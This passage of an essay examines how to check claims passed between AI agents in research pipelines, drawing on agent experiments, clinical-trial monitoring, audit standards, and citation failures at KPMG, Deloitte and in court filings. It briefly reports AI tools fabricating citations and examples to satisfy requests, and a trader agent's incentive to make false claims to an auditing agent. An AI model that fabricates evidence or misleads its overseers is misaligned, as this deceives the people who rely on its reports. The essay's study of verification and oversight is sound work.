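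When assigning the stroke question, a lead agent could require the subagent to quote the passage containing the result and to state who took part and how uncertain the estimate was. A program could confirm the quotation, and a model could check that the note covered the other two points. The lead agent could also ask for the patients' ages without knowing that an age limit exists. But it writes its criteria before anyone has read the sources, so it can't plan for a problem nobody has thought of, such as two trials that define a stroke differently.

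Aiming checks at likely faults can also help more than adding more checks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a system that verified artificial websites aimed each follow-up check at the kinds of defect most likely to be affected. It raised the share of feasible tasks from 70.4% to 87.4% while using nearly the same number of tokens as a single verifier.

### Checking half a percent of the steps

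An agent may take dozens of steps between two handoffs, and checking every step can be worse than checking very few. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) had a small model score each action that a coding agent proposed. If the score was low, the agent suggested alternatives and the small model chose among them. The agent solved 68.48% of 202 programming tasks with no checks, 67.16% with every step checked, and 72.28% with 0.47% of steps checked.

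The 72.28% is probably optimistic. Zou and colleagues picked these tasks because their outcomes varied a lot from run to run, and used the same tasks to choose the score that would trigger a check. The results on the full set of 500 tasks are a better guide.

| Method | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Small verifier, fewest checks | 0.45% | 76.9% | 1.05 |
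| Small verifier, best result | 3.43% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Small untrained verifier at every step | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Agent's own model at every step | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |

Selective checking improved accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, and the result without checking had a spread of 1.4 points. The saving over checking every step is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. The best version also improved a second coding agent by 1.7 points, which makes the small gain more credible.

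In a preliminary test, which steps were checked seemed to matter. The agent solved 75.0% of tasks when every fifth step was checked, slightly fewer than with no checks. It solved 76.6% when only its final steps, 4% of the total, were checked. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. The best result in this test came from checking near the end, whereas Singh and Pawar recommend starting near the beginning.

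These figures don't apply directly to research. Checking in this study means choosing between possible actions, and a poor choice can replace a good action with a worse one. Opening a source to confirm a claim carries less of this risk. Coding agents can also discover earlier mistakes by running the program, whereas a wrong figure in a research note may produce no visible failure. A programming task has one result, solved or not, while a report with 200 claims has many results that people may use separately. Checking 0.47% of those claims would mean checking about one.

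The small verifier also had visible signs to judge by, because a poor coding action often looks poor. The claim "The drug cuts strokes by 12%" looks equally good whether or not the trial had an age limit. A research pipeline would therefore have to select claims by other signs, such as a missing citation, a note that combines several documents, or high stakes. The team could still use a first check that takes little compute to decide where more checking is needed, provided it tests whether that first check finds the errors.

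### Random spot checks

Any rule for selecting claims leaves some kinds of claim unchecked. If a pipeline checks only figures, errors in descriptions can continue down the chain unnoticed. Random selection avoids this because every claim has a chance of being checked.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested spot checks between two GPT-4.1 agents. The trader agent proposed a financial position and made four claims about it, such as that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager agent audited 30% of the proposals. When it checked one randomly chosen claim per audit, 0.6% of the approved proposals broke the rules, compared with 1.0% when it checked all four. The difference is within the variation between runs.

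Bańka and Chudziak explain this by deterrence, since a trader that might be audited has a reason to be honest. Suppose a false claim gains the trader *V* if it succeeds and loses it *L* if it is detected. Ignoring the resources used to write the claims, lying has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). In the main experiment *V* was 1 and *L* was 2, so the threshold was 33%. But the manager audited only 30% of proposals, so under this model the trader would still have gained by lying. The audits of a single claim never found a violation either. The trader evidently had some other reason for rarely breaking the rules, and the results are weak evidence that spot checks caused its honesty. The audits were also perfect, because the manager could compare each claim with the true answer.

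Deterrence is even less relevant when a subagent misreads a table, because the mistake is unintentional. Random checks also correct few errors. If 10 of a report's 200 claims are wrong, checking 20 at random will find one error on average. The chance of finding at least one is 66%.

Spot checks are more useful for measuring error rates. If a team opens the sources for 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%, as long as the check is reliable. Sampling each handoff separately would also show where errors enter. If 60 statements from subagents' notes contain 2 errors, while 60 from the lead agent's drafts contain 12 errors that were not in the notes, the next check should go on the drafts.

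## Graded checking in practice and who answers for the result

Clinical researchers and auditors had to decide how closely to check other people's work long before research pipelines existed. Both professions now check most closely for the errors that would do the most harm.

### Clinical trials: which data to compare with the records

A hospital that takes part in a drug trial copies data from patients' medical records into the trial's forms. Source data verification means comparing those forms with the records. Traditionally, the trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) sent a monitor to each hospital to compare every entry. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this work accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

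Regulators have moved away from checking everything. The main international standard is the ICH E6 guideline. According to *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?*, a 2016 revision encouraged sponsors to monitor data from all hospitals centrally. Galio (2026) reports in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* that the next version, E6(R3), took effect in the European Union in July 2025 and that the US regulator released its final guidance that September.

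Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the sponsor bases the amount of monitoring on the trial's risks, and comparing data with patient records is one of several monitoring methods. The sponsor considers how likely each harm is, whether anyone would detect it, and how much it would affect patients or the reliability of the results. Detectability matters for research agents too, because a doctor may never discover that a report overstated a drug's long-term benefit, whereas a traveller will discover a wrong train time at the station.

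*Evaluation of Data Errors and Monitoring Activities in a Trial in Japan* describes a simple way to grade data by risk. Adverse events, patients' consent and the main outcome counted as high risk, secondary outcomes as medium risk, and everything else as low risk.

Several studies suggest that checking every entry changes little. *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 trials and found that comparing entries with patient records led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data. All data-cleaning methods together corrected 3.7%. Most of the researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for such checks, and they couldn't separate important data from unimportant.

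The I-SPY COVID trial allowed a more direct test. Its staff collected data with a short daily checklist and did no source checks during enrollment, but one of the funders later demanded them. Abbasi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, report that monitors then checked 340,532 data fields and changed 1,234 of them, or 0.36%. The changes altered none of the trial's conclusions. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, about $4,900 for each changed field. The team that ran the trial also wrote this evaluation. Careful data collection had left few errors to find, so the same checks might have been much more useful in a badly run trial.

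In one cancer trial, the value of checking depended on which outcome was being measured. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared results for 533 patients before and after monitors had checked all the important data. The survival result was practically identical after checking, and also when dates of death came from a national register. But the odds ratio for tumour response, where 1 would mean no difference between treatments, fell from 2.45 to 1.67. Most of that change came from differences in the scans that doctors use to judge tumour response. The monitors also missed four patients whom the original data had already shown to be ineligible.

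Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles and found no absolute measure of how accurate source checking is, so a correction rate of 1.1% could mean that the data were good or that the monitors missed many errors. The researchers warn against cutting back on checks without knowing how many serious problems would go undetected.

The comparison with agents fails in three ways. First, most errors these monitors find are random copying slips, which tend to cancel out in a trial with hundreds of patients, but a reader of a research report may rely on a single sentence, where nothing offsets an error. Second, agents make far more errors. Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in about half or more of the researcher agents' notes they sampled, so opening the source is worthwhile at much lower stakes. Third, investigators name a trial's main outcome before it begins, but a lead agent often learns which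 claims matter only after the subagents have reported.

### Auditing: small errors and other people's work

Auditors call an error in a company's accounts material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. This test resembles asking whether an error would change what a doctor does. Auditors set a monetary threshold and plan their work to find errors above it.

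A large company may have subsidiaries in many countries, each with its own auditors. The group auditor, who signs the opinion on the combined accounts, depends on the work of these component auditors. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised), Special Considerations*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), governs this relationship. It applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2023, according to the accountants' institute ICAEW. The group auditor has to direct, supervise and review the component auditors' work, and then judge whether the evidence is sufficient, according to an IAASB factsheet.

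The standard also deals with errors that are too small to matter separately. The accounting firm Barnes Roffe describes aggregation risk as the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed the threshold for the whole group. Suppose an error of $1 million would matter to investors. If the auditors of ten subsidiaries each overlooked $200,000 in the same direction, each error would be too small to matter alone, but the group accounts would be wrong by $2 million. Group auditors therefore set a lower threshold for each subsidiary. A lead agent needs similar caution when it combines ten notes into a recommendation, because each subagent may have left out a caveat that seemed minor on its own.

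Claims are harder to add up than money, however, because there is no common unit for a missing age limit and a wrong date. Component auditors are also trained professionals who can lose their licences, whereas a subagent faces no penalty for carelessness. And auditors don't prepare the accounts they examine, while the lead agent usually reviews the notes and also writes the report based on them.

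### Four failures and the cheapest check for each

The four cases below each show what happens when people pass on a claim without checking it against its source. There is no evidence that any of them involved a multi-agent research system, and one predates language models.

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only 5 of its 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had titles or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to identify. Of the 33 identifiable sources, 12 supported the report's claims, 7 supported them partly and 14 did not. GPTZero sells a citation checker, but according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*, the Financial Times verified the errors, and all the organizations named in the coverage, including UBS and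 Transport for London, disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG removed the report from its websites in 2026.

Looking up three random citations would almost certainly have been enough to stop publication, since the chance that all three were accurate was about 1 in 1,400. To find the false claims, someone had to open the sources. The report apparently cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. A search for the word "agent" would not have caught every case, because the "agents" in the source on the telecoms company KPN were human.

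The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system used to administer welfare. According to letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist enquired in August 2025 about the report's references to two books and an article that did not appear to exist. Deloitte said it had used generative AI to summarize a court case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment (Newsday, 2025).

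A search of a library catalogue would have exposed the missing books, and a program could have compared the quotation with the published judgment. Catching another error required someone to read the source. According to the enquiry, the report used a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney to justify a set of design principles, although Carney argued in it against excessive conditions on welfare. The description of the AI's tasks is also a reason for caution, because completing a citation adds facts to a report. The output needs checking even when the task has a harmless-sounding name such as formatting.

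In 2023 a US judge penalized two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin has since recorded 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

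A free lookup tool from the non-profit Free Law Project shows whether a cited case exists. Hicks points out that it can't show whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, which takes a careful reading, or whether another court has overturned it, which takes a database that tracks later decisions.

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed summaries of the interviews to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent about 100 reports to other American agencies. In February 2003, six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell used the story at the United Nations to argue that Iraq was a threat. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not tried to establish whether Curveball was truthful. CIA officers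 first questioned him in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and the CIA then withdrew the reports. In 2011 he admitted to inventing the story.

The easiest check that could have exposed the lie was an interview by American experts, but the Germans had long refused them access to the source. Every report could at least have stated that no American had questioned the source and that nobody had confirmed the account. This would have taken almost no effort and shown Powell's staff how little evidence they had. Comparing each report with the one before it would not have helped, because all of them could repeat the same lie accurately. Political pressure also affected how officials used the intelligence, so better checking might not have changed the decision.

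### Four levels of checking

The scheme below combines practices from trials and audits with results from experiments on agents. Nobody has tested it as a whole. Each claim passes through every level up to the one it needs.

| Level | Who or what checks | What the check covers | What moves a claim up to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program | The link opens, the reference matches a catalogue, and any quotation or figure appears in the saved page | Nothing: every claim gets this check |
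| 2 | A model in a new session | The passage and the text around it support the claim as worded | Someone may act on the claim, its note combined several documents, or level 1 gave no clear result |
| 3 | A capable model from another family, with search | The primary source's methods and limits, and evidence against the claim | A recommendation depends on the claim, sources conflict, or level 2 left doubt |
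| 4 | A qualified person | The primary source and the finished sentence | An error could affect many people or do harm that nobody can undo |

The claim that a drug "cuts strokes by 12%" would pass level 1, because the trial report contains the figure. At level 2, the checker would see the words "in patients over 75" and reject the claim as worded. At level 3, the checker might find the second trial, which showed no clear reduction. At level 4, a doctor would judge whether the two trials together justify treating anyone.

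Level 1 checks would have caught the invented court cases and Deloitte's missing books. KPMG's claims about AI agents and the article by Carney needed level 2. Curveball's story needed level 4, with an interview in place of a document.

Most of the money would go to the expert. Suppose a report has 200 claims. All of them get an automatic check at 5 cents each, 60 need level 2 (reading a saved passage, 20 cents), 15 need level 3 (a search of the literature, $1.16) and 3 need level 4 (an expert, $40). The $1.16 comes from Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact*, and the other prices are assumptions. The total is about $159, including $120 for the expert. Having the expert check all 200 claims would cost $8,000.

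A team could also set acceptable limits in advance, as sponsors do before a trial. E6(R3) calls for an investigation when results exceed a limit, in case the cause affects the whole trial. A pipeline could open the sources for a random sample of the claims that stopped at level 1. If more than, say, 5% were wrong, the team would move all claims of that kind up to level 2 while it looked for the cause.

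The experiments by Rao, Hirsch, Zhang and their colleagues favour link checks, exact passages and a lead agent that can open documents. But the boundaries between the levels are a matter of judgment, and no experiment has compared this scheme with checking every claim at level 2.

It is also unknown whether a lead agent can assign claims to the right level. Rhodes's tests give reason for doubt, so it would be safer for people to write a fixed list in advance, as in the Japanese trial. The list for a medical pipeline might assign every claim about a dose or side effect to level 4. It would still miss a claim whose importance nobody had foreseen.

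### Who answers for a delegated result

Neither of the professions above would excuse a lead agent for repeating a subagent's misreading of a trial just because it reported the subagent's note accurately. Under E6(R3), a sponsor can transfer any or all of its work on a trial to another company, but it keeps ultimate responsibility. The sponsor also has to oversee important work that this company subcontracts, so a longer chain doesn't reduce its duty.

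In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court held that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). The case involved a brief that cited two fictitious cases, though the lawyer denied having used generative AI to write the section. A public tracker of AI failures summarized the denial correctly but still listed generative AI as the system involved, although the court had not established where the citations came from.

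In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind apply these ideas to agents. They argue that delegating means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. They fear that in a long chain each agent will carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule, so a small misunderstanding at the top can spread to every agent below. GPTZero suspects something similar happened in the KPMG case, where an AI tool may have tried too hard to satisfy a request for examples of AI agents. A lead agent can reduce this risk by telling subagents that "no examples found" is an acceptable answer.

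Tomašev and colleagues recommend delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent should divide the task further. They also recommend more oversight for critical or irreversible tasks, and propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything that follows or stop and ask a person. They report no experiments on the proposed framework. The verification rule suits a task such as copying a figure from a table, but dividing up the question "Is this treatment worth its risks?" won't remove the need for judgment.

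An agent can't accept responsibility in the sense that matters to someone who has been harmed, because it can't pay compensation or lose a licence. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which links an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent permission to act for a limited time. The lead agent can pass on its tasks, but the owner remains responsible. In Deloitte's case, for example, the firm repaid part of its fee.

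The lead agent should be able to produce the evidence for every claim it accepts and state which checks nobody ran, and it should not present an unverified note as an established fact. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance about permissions. It says that when an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat it as a report that someone gave approval. Similarly, a subagent's message that it has "checked the trial report" is evidence of a check, and the lead agent should ask for the relevant passage if much depends on the finding.

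When the IAASB consulted on its revised standard, PwC objected that the draft reduced the responsibility of component auditors and placed too much on the partner in charge of the group audit. Concentrating responsibility in the lead agent would cause the same problem in a research pipeline if subagents took less care because they expected it to review their notes. Subagents are still responsible for saving the exact passage and reporting doubts, even though the lead agent answers for the report.

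### Whether people open the sources

Naming someone as responsible for a result protects readers only if that person checks it. According to a spokesperson cited in The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG already expected its staff to validate AI content and verify sources, but the policy did not stop the report from being published.

Ordinary readers rarely follow a citation. A 2020 study of English Wikipedia by Piccardi and colleagues found that readers clicked a reference about once in every 300 page views. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Most of these people had little at stake, and a professional preparing a guideline would presumably check more often. Still, given these figures, it is unwise to count on readers to find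 a pipeline's errors.

People who check still miss errors, as the monitors in the cancer trial and the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study did. Tomašev and colleagues note that verifying long records of an agent's reasoning is tiring, which makes errors harder to spot, and that nobody yet knows how many agents one expert can reliably oversee.

A person asked to approve a report with 200 links will probably open a few of them and trust the rest. The same person could realistically examine three claims, each shown with the passage it relies on and a list of the checks nobody has run. The record should name the person and the claims they examined, because a signature on the whole report would suggest that someone had read every source.
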